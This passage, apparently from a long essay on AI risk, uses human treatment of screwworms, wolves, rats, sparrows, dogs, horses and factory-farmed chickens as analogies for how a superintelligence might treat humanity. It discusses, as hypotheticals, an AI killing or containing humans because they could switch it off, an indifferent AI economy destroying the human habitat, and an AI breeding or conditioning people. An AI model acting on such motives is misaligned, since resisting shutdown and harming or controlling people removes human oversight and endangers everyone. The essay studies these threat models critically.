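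The case for extinction is that screwworms cause great suffering, kill livestock and occasionally kill people. One objection is that a species might have intrinsic value, and another is that screwworms might do something useful in nature, such as holding down deer numbers. Kaebnick and colleagues find little evidence of ecological damage in the places already cleared of the fly. Most of them consider the argument for full extinction compelling. They also suggest that the fly's recent return strengthens the argument, since a permanent solution may require eradicating the fly everywhere.

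They are more cautious about the mosquitoes that spread malaria, even though malaria kills more than half a million people a year and the case for extinction is arguably stronger. The mosquitoes carry the parasite that causes the disease, and people might eliminate the parasite with vaccines, bed nets, better health care and perhaps temporary suppression of the mosquitoes. They would allow gene drives against rats and mice on islands only if the risk of wiping out the species worldwide were negligible.

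Kaebnick and colleagues propose that deliberate extinction should require extremely compelling reasons and confidence that other species face little risk. They say local people, and Indigenous peoples in particular, should have the main say over releases on their land, but a full extinction also concerns people who live far away. Kaebnick and colleagues offer no formula that would settle every case. The Hastings Center, which co-organised their workshop, warns in a follow-up, *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, that the argument does little to justify an aggressive "God Squad", the nickname of a US committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act.

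Kaebnick and colleagues also suspect that people are willing to eradicate screwworms partly because they dislike parasites or feel that flies rank low among living things. Conservationists, for example, have killed off the lice that lived only on endangered condors. This precedent is troubling because a superintelligence might value humans as little as those conservationists valued the lice.

### How far the threat motive carries over

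In almost all of these cases, people acted because a species harmed them, their livestock or wildlife they valued. An AI could have a similar motive without human appetites or emotions, because people might switch it off before it achieved its goal, as in Russell's coffee example.

Humans would also pose a more serious threat to an AI than river snails pose to a city, because they could cut its power, attack its data centres or build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Their position would therefore be closer to that of wolves than to that of snails, at least until they could no longer harm the AI.

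But people don't eradicate everything that threatens them. Snakes kill roughly 100,000 people a year, and no government is trying to eradicate snakes. Doing so would be extremely difficult, antivenom is cheaper, and many people would object. People can also sometimes remove a threat without removing the animal, as in the proposal to attack the malaria parasite and spare the mosquito. An AI could do the same by taking away humans' weapons and advanced computers. Humans would lose much of their autonomy but might live reasonably well. The AI would still have to police billions of people indefinitely, and the return of the screwworm shows that containment can fail. If killing everyone were easier and more reliable, an AI that gave human lives no weight would have little reason to contain them instead.

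Many targets survived because removing them was too difficult. City rats have outlasted centuries of trapping, and screwworms persist in South America because eradicating them there would cost too much. This kind of protection weakens as technology improves. The area of island land treated for pests each year grew exponentially from the 1960s onwards, and genetic methods may eradicate some insects as poison eradicated rats on islands. Humans would be hard for a human army to exterminate because they live on every continent and are good at hiding, but it is much less clear that this would stop a superintelligence.

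People have sometimes shown restraint even as their power to eradicate animals has grown. Scientists developing gene drives for island rodents, for example, are trying to confine the drives to particular populations so that they don't wipe out whole species. They do this because they care about what would be lost, and an AI would not come to care about that just by becoming more capable.

### The return of the wolf

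Wolves are strong evidence that people can change their minds about an animal they tried to eradicate. The US government protected wolves under the Endangered Species Act in the 1970s. In 1995 and 1996, biologists released 31 wolves from Canada in Yellowstone, about 70 years after government hunters had cleared the park of them. By then few Americans kept livestock in wolf country, and many liked the idea of wild wolves. A conservation group also paid ranchers for animals that wolves killed, which lowered the cost of sparing the wolves.

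Despite this tolerance, officials still kill wolves that attack livestock. In 2011, Congress removed federal protection from wolves in Idaho and Montana, and both states have since allowed hunting. The European Union lowered the wolf's protected status in 2025, after wolf numbers and attacks on livestock had risen. These decisions suggest that support for wolves weakens when they become harder to live with.

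A superintelligence might similarly come to tolerate humans once they could no longer threaten it, but only if it saw some value in them and enough were still alive. Americans could bring wolves back to Yellowstone because many had survived in Canada. By the time Tasmanians decided to protect the thylacine, too few were left for the species to recover.

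## Wild species that thrive in places built by humans

Rats and house sparrows are synanthropes, wild species that do well in places humans have built without being kept by people. They have spread across most of the world alongside humans with very little goodwill from them, whereas the wolves of Yellowstone came back because people wanted them there. Synanthropes are the main evidence that a species can live beside a far more powerful one that gives its interests no weight.

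Domesticated animals differ from synanthropes, the wild species that thrive around people, because people keep them and choose which of them breed. Feral animals live wild but descend from domesticated ones, like city pigeons, whose ancestors people bred for food and for carrying messages. Invasive species are ones that people have moved outside their native range, where they spread and do damage. These labels can overlap. The brown rat is both a synanthrope and an invasive species in much of the world. London's red foxes are synanthropes but aren't invasive, because they are native to England. Guam's brown tree snake is invasive but doesn't need buildings or rubbish to survive.

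Synanthropes keep more autonomy than most animals that live near people. A city rat chooses its own mate, nest and route to the bins. Its welfare is harder to judge, since it may eat well but will probably die within about a year.

### Food, warmth and shelter

People rarely set out to help synanthropes, the wild species that thrive around humans. A restaurant heats its kitchen for the cooks and throws away leftovers, and rats can use both the warmth and the food. Cities are also warmer than the surrounding countryside, their gardens contain plants that animals can eat, and their buildings are full of gaps to nest in.

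Coyotes and birds of prey eat rats, but predators tend to avoid the most crowded parts of cities, and feral cats catch surprisingly few. But cities have their own dangers, especially cars and pets.

Santini, González‐Suárez and colleagues (2018), in *One strategy does not fit all*, searched the scientific literature for mammals that biologists regularly record in towns and cities and found 190 species, about 3.4% of all mammal species. They classed 105 as dwellers, which find everything they need in the city, and 39 as visitors, which come in from the surrounding countryside. The other 46 fitted both descriptions. Bats accounted for 78 of the 190 species and carnivores for 36.

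They then compared the urban species with non-urban relatives from the same parts of the world, using a statistical method that accounts for similarities between related species. Larger litters were the only trait they linked to city life in every group, probably because cities kill many animals and species that breed quickly can replace their losses. Most bats have one pup a year, but typical urban bats have two. A varied diet helped carnivores, primates and rodents, and a large brain helped mainly the visitors. The evidence on litters was weakest for shrews, hedgehogs and their relatives, where the sample was small and the best-fitting model included no direct effect of any trait.

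Santini and colleagues describe the city as a filter. The species that succeed there mostly had the right traits before they encountered cities, unlike other mammals. Some of those other mammals may never have lived near a city, so 3.4% probably understates the share that could cope with one.

Cities covered only about 0.3% of the world's land in 2000, so a species that can't live in them may still have plenty of room elsewhere. The same would be true of humans if an AI's facilities took up as little space. People would have to live among the machines, as synanthropes live among humans, only if the machines spread over most of the planet. Humans would have some advantages there, since they eat almost anything and have large brains, but they usually have one child at a time and take many years to raise it.

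### Rats in 16 cities

*Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) estimates rat trends in 16 cities, 13 of them in the United States, using 7 to 17 years of public complaints and inspection records. Rat numbers rose in 11 cities, most strongly in Washington, D.C. They fell in New Orleans, Louisville and Tokyo, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St. Louis.

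Complaints are an imperfect measure because they depend on people reporting what they see. But they closely matched trapping results in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities. Richardson and colleagues also left out cities that had changed how they collected reports. Their method tracks change over time and doesn't measure how many rats any city has.

Rats increased most in cities that had warmed the most, had little greenery and had dense human populations. Together with winter cold and the city's wealth, these factors accounted for 66% of the variation between cities, and warming made up about two-fifths of that. Warmth could let rats feed and breed for more of the year. But sightings didn't rise faster in winter than in summer, as they should have if that were the whole explanation. Sixteen cities are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, and none of the cities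 were tropical.

Washington's rats seem to have benefited from a warmer climate and a denser human population, though people did not bring about either change for the rats' sake. Taking away rats' food seems to work better than trying to kill them. New York greatly increased its use of poison between 2014 and 2019, but rat sightings kept rising. The city later required buildings in some neighborhoods to put rubbish in bins instead of leaving bags on the sidewalk, and early figures suggest that rat complaints there may have fallen.

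Rats can also lose their food for reasons that have nothing to do with them. When restaurants closed because of COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, US health officials warned that hungry rats might behave unusually or aggressively.

### The house sparrow's decline

House sparrows had lived among people for thousands of years, and few birds seemed better suited to cities. Their numbers fell in the early twentieth century, when cars replaced horses and sparrows lost the grain that horses had spilled in the streets. A second decline began in city centers across Europe in the late 1980s. Britain now has fewer than half as many house sparrows as it had in the 1970s.

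Researchers have proposed several causes for the sparrows' decline. One is a loss of nest sites, since builders close the gaps under roofs where sparrows nest when they repair or insulate a house. Another is a shortage of insects. Adult sparrows can live on seeds and crumbs, but chicks need the protein in insects, which are scarcer where paving has replaced plants. *Supplementary feeding increases nestling feather corticosterone early in the breeding season* describes an experiment in Leicester in which sparrows raised more young when researchers gave them mealworms. This suggests food was limiting the number of young, but it doesn't prove that a lack of insects caused the decline, because the extra young may not have survived to breed.

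Disease may also have contributed, and *Avian malaria-mediated population decline of a widespread iconic bird species* (2019) argues that malaria did. Food was probably more important in the countryside, where modern farming leaves less seed on the ground in winter. *Assessing factors associated with changes in the numbers of birds visiting gardens* reports that sparrow populations did better where researchers spread extra seed on farmland.

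Sparrow declines are best documented in wealthier countries, and *Contrasting morphometric responses to increasing urbanisation in congeneric sparrow species* suggests that economic development may be changing cities in ways that harm the birds. If so, sparrows did well in early cities partly because those cities were untidy. People who insulate their roofs want lower heating bills and probably never think about sparrows. Thousands of such decisions could remove a species from a city without anyone intending it.

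Animals can also be numerous in a place where they breed poorly. Kestrels nest at high densities in Vienna, where old buildings offer attractive nest sites, but *Hard times in the city* (Sumasgutner, Nemeth and colleagues, 2014) found that they raised few young because there wasn't enough prey. Jackdaws have a similar problem because, according to *Happy to breed in the city?*, the human food waste they eat contains only a third to a half as much protein as insects. Ecologists call such a place an ecological trap, because it attracts animals that would breed better elsewhere.

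### Humans beside an AI economy

Synanthropes, wild species that thrive around humans, show that human indifference to a species does not have to end in its extinction. But their survival depends on conditions they don't control and usually can't influence, and humans living beside an indifferent superintelligence could be in the same position.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines how those conditions might disappear in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies automate their management and then their other work, because any company that doesn't will fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, but they also sell people very cheap goods, which makes it hard for regulators to show that anyone is being harmed. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen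 that humans need and machines do not. No company or machine decides to kill humanity, much as nobody decided to rid city centers of sparrows.

People, unlike sparrows, would see this coming. Critch answers that by then the machines would be well defended and people would depend on them for basic needs. Minsky had earlier made a similar argument about switching off a computer that runs the economy. The story is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how likely any of this is.

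Heat may be the most serious problem. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that even if an AI had no reason to hunt down people in remote places, they would still have to live with the side effects of an industry that could double in size very quickly, including its waste heat.

Humans use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An economy that gave off 60 times as much heat as ours would add 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs, which would probably warm the planet by one or two degrees Celsius. If our economy doubled every year, it would reach that point in about six years. After ten years it would be adding about 17%, enough to make most of the planet too hot for people. These rough figures assume an energy source like nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since most of that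 sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would compete with crops for land.

Farmland and water are therefore at risk even if the temperature stays tolerable. *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (Nolan, 2025) describes a data center that Meta is building in rural Louisiana. It will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice as much as New Orleans uses on its hottest days, and the local utility is building three gas plants to supply it. One such site does not threaten the food supply, but an economy that kept building them regardless of whether people had enough to eat could.

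Breathable air would probably last longer. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use only a few percent of the atmosphere's oxygen, so machines would have to remove oxygen on purpose or consume it on an enormous scale. However, pollution could make the air dangerous much sooner.

The machines' waste would also be less useful to humans than restaurant leftovers are to rats. Rats and humans eat many of the same things, but a data center mostly discards warm air and worn-out hardware. But people are much better than rats at using scraps. They could tap a power line to heat greenhouses or grow crops under lamps, at least until the machines began to treat them as pests.

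Buildings made for machines may not suit people the way houses suit mice. Mice can live in houses because they, like people, need air, water and shelter from the cold. Today's data centers still have corridors and breathable air because technicians work in them. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands with no technicians inside. The container was filled with dry nitrogen, which would have suffocated a person within minutes. When Microsoft raised it two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The engineers suspected that this was partly because there was no oxygen to corrode the parts and nobody to bump into them.

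An AI economy would presumably start in cities and factories that people had built for themselves, so people could probably live beside it at first. The danger to humans would grow as machines replaced those places with ones designed only for machines.

### The cost of keeping Earth livable

An AI could prevent much of this harm by building more slowly or building elsewhere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year, and would mean giving up a minuscule share of the resources they could eventually reach. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably mean giving up less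 than a billionth of those resources.

Soares considers an AI that gives no weight to humans. He argues that it would not have to choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things, because it could take both. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that an AI would most likely consume the Earth and wipe out humanity in the process.

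These positions are closer than they look. Even if keeping humans required only a small sacrifice, an AI would make it only if it cared about them at least slightly or had some other reason to keep them. Christiano thinks it might well care a little. Even then, an AI might refuse. Redwood Research notes that a month's delay could seem like a large sacrifice to an impatient AI, and Christiano worries most about AIs fighting one another, when a few days could decide who wins.

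Rats do not need humans to care about them because they can eat human rubbish. Helping sparrows takes a little effort. A British builder can fit a hollow brick for small birds to nest in for about £35, but hardly any builders did so until people who liked the birds began to campaign for it.

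## Domestication and the loss of autonomy

The wolves that became dogs probably first lived as city foxes do now, feeding on scraps near people who did not keep them. Over thousands of years, their descendants changed in body and temperament until they were clearly a different animal. Biologists usually define domestication as heritable change of this kind in a population that humans manage. A stray that has never had an owner is still a dog, because it inherited these changes from its parents.

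Taming changes only the individual animal. *The Australian dingo* describes a tamed animal as a wild one that has become used to people and gets some of its care from them. It quotes the geographer Jared Diamond's example of Hannibal's war elephants, which were tamed wild animals, like Asian work elephants today. Their calves would have been born wild, so trainers had to start again with each generation.

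Researchers still disagree about where domestication begins. *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* uses a definition in which humans take control of an organism's reproduction and care, over many generations, to secure a steady supply of what it provides. *Unravelling domestication* describes a much wider proposed definition, which covers every organism whose evolution humans have significantly altered, including rats and body lice. Its supporters prefer to say that mice evolved domestication traits, because saying that people domesticated mice implies a plan that may never have existed. They have a point about planning, but the narrower definition is more useful for asking how much control a species has lost, since nobody decides which body lice breed.

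### Routes into domestication

*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* describes three routes to domestication proposed by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, and *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* gives examples of two of them.

- On the commensal route, wild animals move into places where people live and gradually become used to them, as wolves did.
- On the prey route, hunters manage a species they eat more and more closely until they are herding it.
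- On the directed route, people who already know what domestication is set out to domesticate a particular wild species, as fur farmers did with mink and silver foxes.

Only the directed route starts with a plan. The first people to tolerate wolves near their camps could not have been aiming at spaniels.

Domesticated mammals tend to differ from their wild relatives in similar ways, a pattern biologists call the domestication syndrome. *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* lists tameness, longer-lasting juvenile behaviour, changes in brain and tooth size, differently shaped ears and tails, altered stress hormones and changes in how often females come into heat. White patches of fur are also common.

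The best-known evidence comes from a Soviet experiment that Dmitri Belyaev began in the 1950s. His team took foxes from fur farms and bred only the tamest. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some foxes wagged their tails and had floppy ears, curly tails or white spots, none of which the team had selected for. Other researchers later bred wild-caught rats for tameness alone, and the rats also changed in other ways.

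One explanation involves neural crest cells, which travel through the early embryo and develop into pigment cells, parts of the face, and the part of the adrenal glands that helps produce the fear response. If breeding from the calmest animals favours embryos with slightly fewer or less active neural crest cells, it could also leave patches of skin without pigment and shorten the snout.

*The neural crest cell hypothesis* (Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright, 2021) rejects this as a unified explanation of domestication. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) argues that the shared changes came mainly from people disrupting how animals reproduced in the wild. For example, a ram no longer needs to win fights if a farmer decides which ram breeds. The paper also notes that some researchers doubt whether there is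 a single syndrome at all. The traits don't appear in every domesticated species, and Belyaev's foxes came from stock that fur farmers had already bred for decades, so some of the changes may have started before the experiment. There is much stronger evidence that selection can make a population tamer than that tameness brings a fixed set of other traits with it.

### Livestock, dogs and wolves by the numbers

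Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* that the world's mammalian livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, humans about 390 million, and all wild land mammals about 22 million. Pigs alone weigh almost twice as much as all wild land mammals combined.

Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that domesticated mammals outweigh wild land mammals by 30 to 1. Adding about 20 million tonnes of dogs and 2 million tonnes of cats to the livestock gives 652 million tonnes, which is 29.6 times the 22 million tonnes of wild land mammals.

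The wild figure is the least certain because researchers had population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and used a model for the rest. Their range for wild land mammals is 13 to 38 million tonnes, which would put the ratio between 50 and 17. Including whales, seals and other marine mammals lowers it to about 11. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species, which would also lower the ratio to 12 or less. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, called the population sizes behind that estimate unreasonably high and noted that ten species made up about 85% of the weight. Domesticated mammals far outweigh wild ones on all of these estimates.

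The gap has grown quickly. A later study by the same group found that the total weight of wild mammals on land and at sea fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million today, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals together now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. In 1850 they weighed around 200 million, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

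Dogs also far outnumber wolves. Our World in Data found that most estimates put the number of dogs between 700 and 900 million, though Greenspoon and colleagues used a figure close to a billion. Nobody has counted the world's wolves, but there are probably a few hundred thousand, which would mean thousands of dogs for every wolf. Many of those dogs are strays or village dogs that find their own mates and much of their own food, so they have more autonomy than pets.

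The world's cattle now weigh about 420 million tonnes, more than all of humanity, but the last aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627.

### Was it a good bargain for the animals?

The journalist Stephen Budiansky argued in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that domestic animals chose humans as much as humans chose them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Answering the Call of the Domesticated* (1992) puts it. Publishers Weekly's review of the book explains that he sees domestication as a product of evolution rather than a human invention. After the last ice age, some animals stayed near people for food and protection, and they prospered. Kirkus Reviews reports his conclusion that these animals are partners of humans rather than their slaves. He accepts that many of them can no longer survive without people, but he still considers the strategy a great success, according to First Things'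 *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*.

The argument is right that people did not simply seize every species they domesticated, and the biomass figures support the claim that staying close to humans helped animals leave more descendants. But it is misleading to say that the animals "chose" domestication. Some wolves were less afraid of people than others, and the bolder ones ate better and left more pups. Those wolves did not agree to an arrangement on behalf of dogs born 15,000 years later, and those dogs cannot withdraw from it if people change the terms.

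Counting descendants also leaves out welfare and autonomy. By that measure, chickens are a great success, and humans would be too if an AI bred a trillion of them for its own purposes.

Budiansky's defenders could argue that a sheep on a decent farm may well be better off than a wild one, because wild animals starve, freeze and get eaten. But that depends on the farm and has nothing to do with how many sheep there are. Domestication also looks less beneficial for humans than for sheep, because people already have farms, houses and hospitals. They would be giving up control of their future to improve lives that are already much safer than a wild sheep's.

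### The working horse

Horses had a secure place in the American economy until engines could do their work. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Horses disappeared from the cities sooner. The number of horses off the farm fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

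Tractors replaced farm horses gradually. Early tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. No tractor could do that until a smaller model appeared in 1924. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. The animals' remaining jobs then disappeared one by one. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than 10 days that year.

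Keeping a horse was expensive because it ate whether or not it worked. Each one needed about three acres of cropland, and in 1915 the country used 93 million acres to feed its horses and mules. By 1960 it needed only 5 million. Farmers used the freed land to grow food for people and to graze cattle.

Much of the decline happened because farmers bred fewer animals. They reportedly raised only half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918, and the older animals died off. Others were slaughtered, increasingly for pet food. Canned dog food made from horse meat had been on sale since 1922, and by Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants killed about 3.4 million horses and mules for animal food between 1940 and 1958, roughly as many as remained on farms in 1958. He attributes to this slaughter about 40% of the animals that "disappeared" from farms in the last decade of that period. But he measured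 disappearances by the yearly fall in the total, which births had partly offset, so the share of dying animals that became pet food must have been lower.

Horses survived because some people wanted them for purposes a tractor could not serve. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million, almost all of them for recreation. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* (2023) gives 6.65 million, but this figure comes from an industry body and may not be comparable with the earlier ones. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* (2023) contrasts the fate of donkeys and mules with that of Thoroughbreds, which people breed for racing. Mules were useful mainly for work, and few people wanted to watch them race.

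Americans had about one horse or mule for every four people in 1920 and now have about one horse for every fifty. The remaining horses may live better than the ones that hauled coal. But replacing horses with machines eliminated most of the population within two human generations, and people kept only as many for sport and company as they were willing to pay for.

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the 1980s that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The comparison fits wages better than survival, because people who lose their jobs can still own land, vote and decide whether to have children, which horses could not do. These protections would last only as long as humans kept enough control to enforce them. If a superintelligence controlled the land and had no use for human labour, the number of people would depend on whether it wanted them for something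 else and on what else it could do with the land that fed them.

### What would an AI breed humans for?

A LessWrong post, *Are we the Wolves now?*, describes how a superintelligence might breed humans, as people bred dogs, for obedience, calm temperaments, efficient bodies and minds specialised for particular tasks. Specialised minds and efficient bodies would be useful only if the AI needed human workers. It might need them for a while if it had too few robots, but it could presumably build machines that did the work better. Obedience and calm would make humans easier to manage, but they would not be a reason to keep humans.

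A more plausible motive is that the AI values some human qualities but not humans as they are. People who liked the loyalty and alertness of wolves bred them into animals with more of the qualities they liked and fewer of those they didn't. Some ended up with flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. If training left an AI with a lasting desire for human approval, it might prefer people who approve of everything to ordinary humans, who are hard to please. An AI that liked only some human qualities could therefore be more dangerous to human nature than an indifferent one, though probably less dangerous to human survival.

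Selective breeding would be a slow way to get such people. Foxes can breed at about a year old, so Belyaev's six generations took only a few years. Six human generations would take at least 150 years. Doglike traits were widespread among the foxes after 42 generations, which would take humans more than a thousand years. A patient AI might accept the delay, especially if keeping humans took few resources. For an AI in a hurry, the post suggests editing genes and growing babies in artificial wombs, though the AI would still have to wait for the children to grow up. One commenter pointed out that an AI could instead shape people psychologically, through rewards and punishments. That would work on living adults, and it is more like training an elephant than breeding a dog.

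### Dependence without breeding

The computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) uses the wolf-to-dog story in this looser sense in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London. He describes his own two dogs, which eat well, see a vet and do no work. He then imagines a "Dog AI Life" in which software orders a person's groceries, detects illness before symptoms appear and arranges their social life. Wolves came to the campfire for warmth and scraps, and Jones asks where AI's campfires are and who is choosing to sit by them.

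Nothing in this picture changes anyone's genes, so in biological terms it is taming rather than domestication. Jones isn't forecasting a superintelligence. He thinks talk of a machine takeover distracts from nearer dangers such as disinformation, and most of his examples are products that exist or nearly do. One example is sensors that let older people live at home while software monitors them for falls and unusual behaviour. His team at Swansea University built an alternative that shows the data to the residents themselves, as heatmaps or stories, and lets them decide what to do about it.

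He also describes a "Cat AI Life", in which people use AI but can refuse it or leave, as a cat goes out through its flap at night. This is the most useful part of the lecture for judging autonomy, because two people could receive the same help when only one of them could manage without it. One person might be able to leave by cancelling a subscription, but a whole society could find it much harder, as in Minsky's example of computers that run an economy.

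American farmers experienced a mild version of this when they switched from horses to tractors. They could raise their own horses and grow the feed, but they had to buy tractors and fuel. The Horse Association of America blamed this loss of self-sufficiency for many farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode are unconvinced that the dependence was a serious problem. Tractors accounted for only about 6% of farmers' production and living expenses in 1955, and they freed farmers from having to find hired help at busy times. By then, though, farmers could not have returned to horses quickly, because most of the horses were gone and other crops and animals occupied the land that had fed them.

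Farmers could accept that dependence partly because a tractor has no goals and several companies competed to sell them one. A superintelligence that ran the farms, power stations and hospitals might have no competitor, and it could change the terms once people had forgotten how to do the work. People's children would still be born with every ability their ancestors had, just as a work elephant's calf is born no tamer than a wild one. They could in principle relearn the work, but billions of people would depend on the superintelligence for food while they did.

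## Factory farming and fates worse than extinction

Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, depend on humans as completely as any society could depend on a superintelligence. People give them food, warmth and shelter for about six weeks and then kill them. Most broilers live on factory farms, which confine large numbers of animals, usually indoors, to produce meat, eggs or milk as cheaply as possible. These farms suggest that a stronger species might keep a weaker one alive in huge numbers, but in conditions so bad that extinction would have been better for it.

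### How chickens ended up in sheds

A century ago, American farmers kept chickens mainly for eggs. In 1923, Cecile Steele, a farmer in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks and received 500 by mistake. She raised them for meat, sold them at a profit, and within a few years had a shed for 10,000. Farmers were also learning to add vitamin D to feed. Chickens need sunlight to make the vitamin themselves, so the new feed let farmers keep them indoors all year.

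Breeders then changed the bird itself. In the late 1940s, the grocery chain A&P sponsored a national "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest to find a meatier chicken. Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against factory farming, says the contest helped establish several of today's breeding companies. Two firms, Aviagen and Cobb-Vantress, now control the genetics of most broilers.

None of these people had to want chickens to suffer. Farmers sold meat by weight, and shoppers compared prices. A farmer who gives each bird more room gets less meat from the same shed and has to charge more for it. If shoppers won't pay the difference, the farmer loses business to neighbours who crowd their birds. The market discourages some suffering, since a bird that dies before slaughter earns nothing, but a lame bird that keeps eating still gains weight. Breeders who select for fast growth and low feed costs will therefore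 tolerate a lot of pain as long as it doesn't reduce the amount of meat.

Factory farming achieved its goal of producing cheap meat in large quantities. Between 1960 and 2004, American poultry prices rose half as fast as other consumer prices, and by 2005 Americans ate about four times as much chicken per person as in 1950.

Much of the pain would be cheap to prevent. Sentient's *Raising Slower Growing Chickens Could Reduce Their Suffering for a Lower Cost* reports an estimate that switching to slower-growing breeds would spare each bird 15 to 100 hours of suffering for about $1 more per kilogram of meat. Yet Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* says that food companies that promised to switch have struggled to do so, and that many blame cost pressures. An extra dollar is a small sacrifice for most shoppers in rich countries, but it can seriously disadvantage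 a company whose rivals don't pay it.

### How many animals live this way

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The great majority were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The UN records fish by weight, so nobody has an exact count of them.

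Far fewer animals are alive at any one time than are killed in a year, because a broiler shed can hold several flocks a year. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) puts the number alive at about 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion farmed fish.

No government agency regularly counts how many of these animals live on factory farms. For the United States, researchers at the Sentience Institute estimate the share by combining the agricultural census, which records how many animals each farm has, with the Environmental Protection Agency's size thresholds for concentrated feeding operations. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports their estimate that factory farms held 99% of American livestock in 2022, though only 75% of cows. The thresholds depend on the number of animals and ignore floor space, so a large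 farm with plenty of room would count as a factory farm, though such farms are probably rare.

The worldwide estimate is much weaker. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any given time, live on factory farms, along with virtually all farmed fish. They warn that the figure for land animals relies heavily on numbers from the Worldwatch Institute, whose method is unclear. The exact percentage is not very reliable, but most farmed animals very likely live on factory farms, because most farmed land animals are chickens and farmers keep chickens more intensively than almost any other livestock.

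### The life of a broiler

Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* describes a University of Alberta experiment with three kinds of chicken. Two came from strains that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial breed from 2005. At 56 days, the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. All three groups ate the same modern feed, so the difference came from their genes. Over the first six weeks, the 1957 birds ate 2.9 kilograms of feed for every kilogram they gained, and the 2005 birds ate 1.7.

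Better feed also helped chickens grow faster. WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, reports that a modern broiler on 2001 feed reached 1.8 kilograms in 32 days, while a 1950s-type bird on 1957 feed would have taken 101 days. Farmers now usually slaughter broilers at about 42 days in the European Union and 47 in the United States, although chickens can live for years.

A broiler chicken's muscles grow faster than its bones, which strains its legs. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues sent trained vets to 176 British flocks to score the gait of about 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% scored 3 or worse, and 3.3% could barely walk or couldn't walk at all. The true figures for Britain were probably higher, since only companies that volunteered took part. *Lameness and its relationship with health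 and production measures in broiler chickens* (Granquist, Vasdal and colleagues, 2019) found that about 19% of Norwegian birds scored 3 or worse at only 29 days.

Lameness seems to be painful for broiler chickens. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame birds chose feed containing painkillers and walked better after taking them.

Knowles and colleagues found that the main risk factors were linked to fast growth. Longer periods of darkness improved walking, for example, probably because chickens stop eating in the dark. The Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* found no significant difference in leg disorders between production types. But it examined birds that had died or that farmers had put down, so it could have missed differences among lame birds that survived to slaughter.

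Fast growth also causes ascites in some birds, in which the heart and lungs can't keep up with the body's growth and fluid collects in the abdomen. Big, fast-growing birds also produce more heat, which they have trouble losing in a crowded shed.

Their parents carry the same genes for fast growth but have to live long enough to breed. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become too fat to stay healthy or fertile, so farmers keep them hungry, sometimes feeding them only every other day.

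Even within this system, some of the suffering was avoidable. In one of the five British companies, only 8.5% of birds walked badly on the vets' first visit, compared with 23 to 30% in the others. Knowles and colleagues nevertheless expected most changes that would help the birds' legs to also reduce growth and production.

### Counting hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute tries to measure how long animals spend in pain. Its researchers estimate how common each problem is, how long it lasts and how bad it feels. They count any unpleasant experience as pain, including hunger and frustration, and sort it into four levels. "Annoying" pain is the mildest. "Hurtful" pain makes it hard to enjoy anything or concentrate on a task. "Disabling" pain is continuously distressing and prevents almost all enjoyment. "Excruciating" pain is unbearable even for a few seconds.

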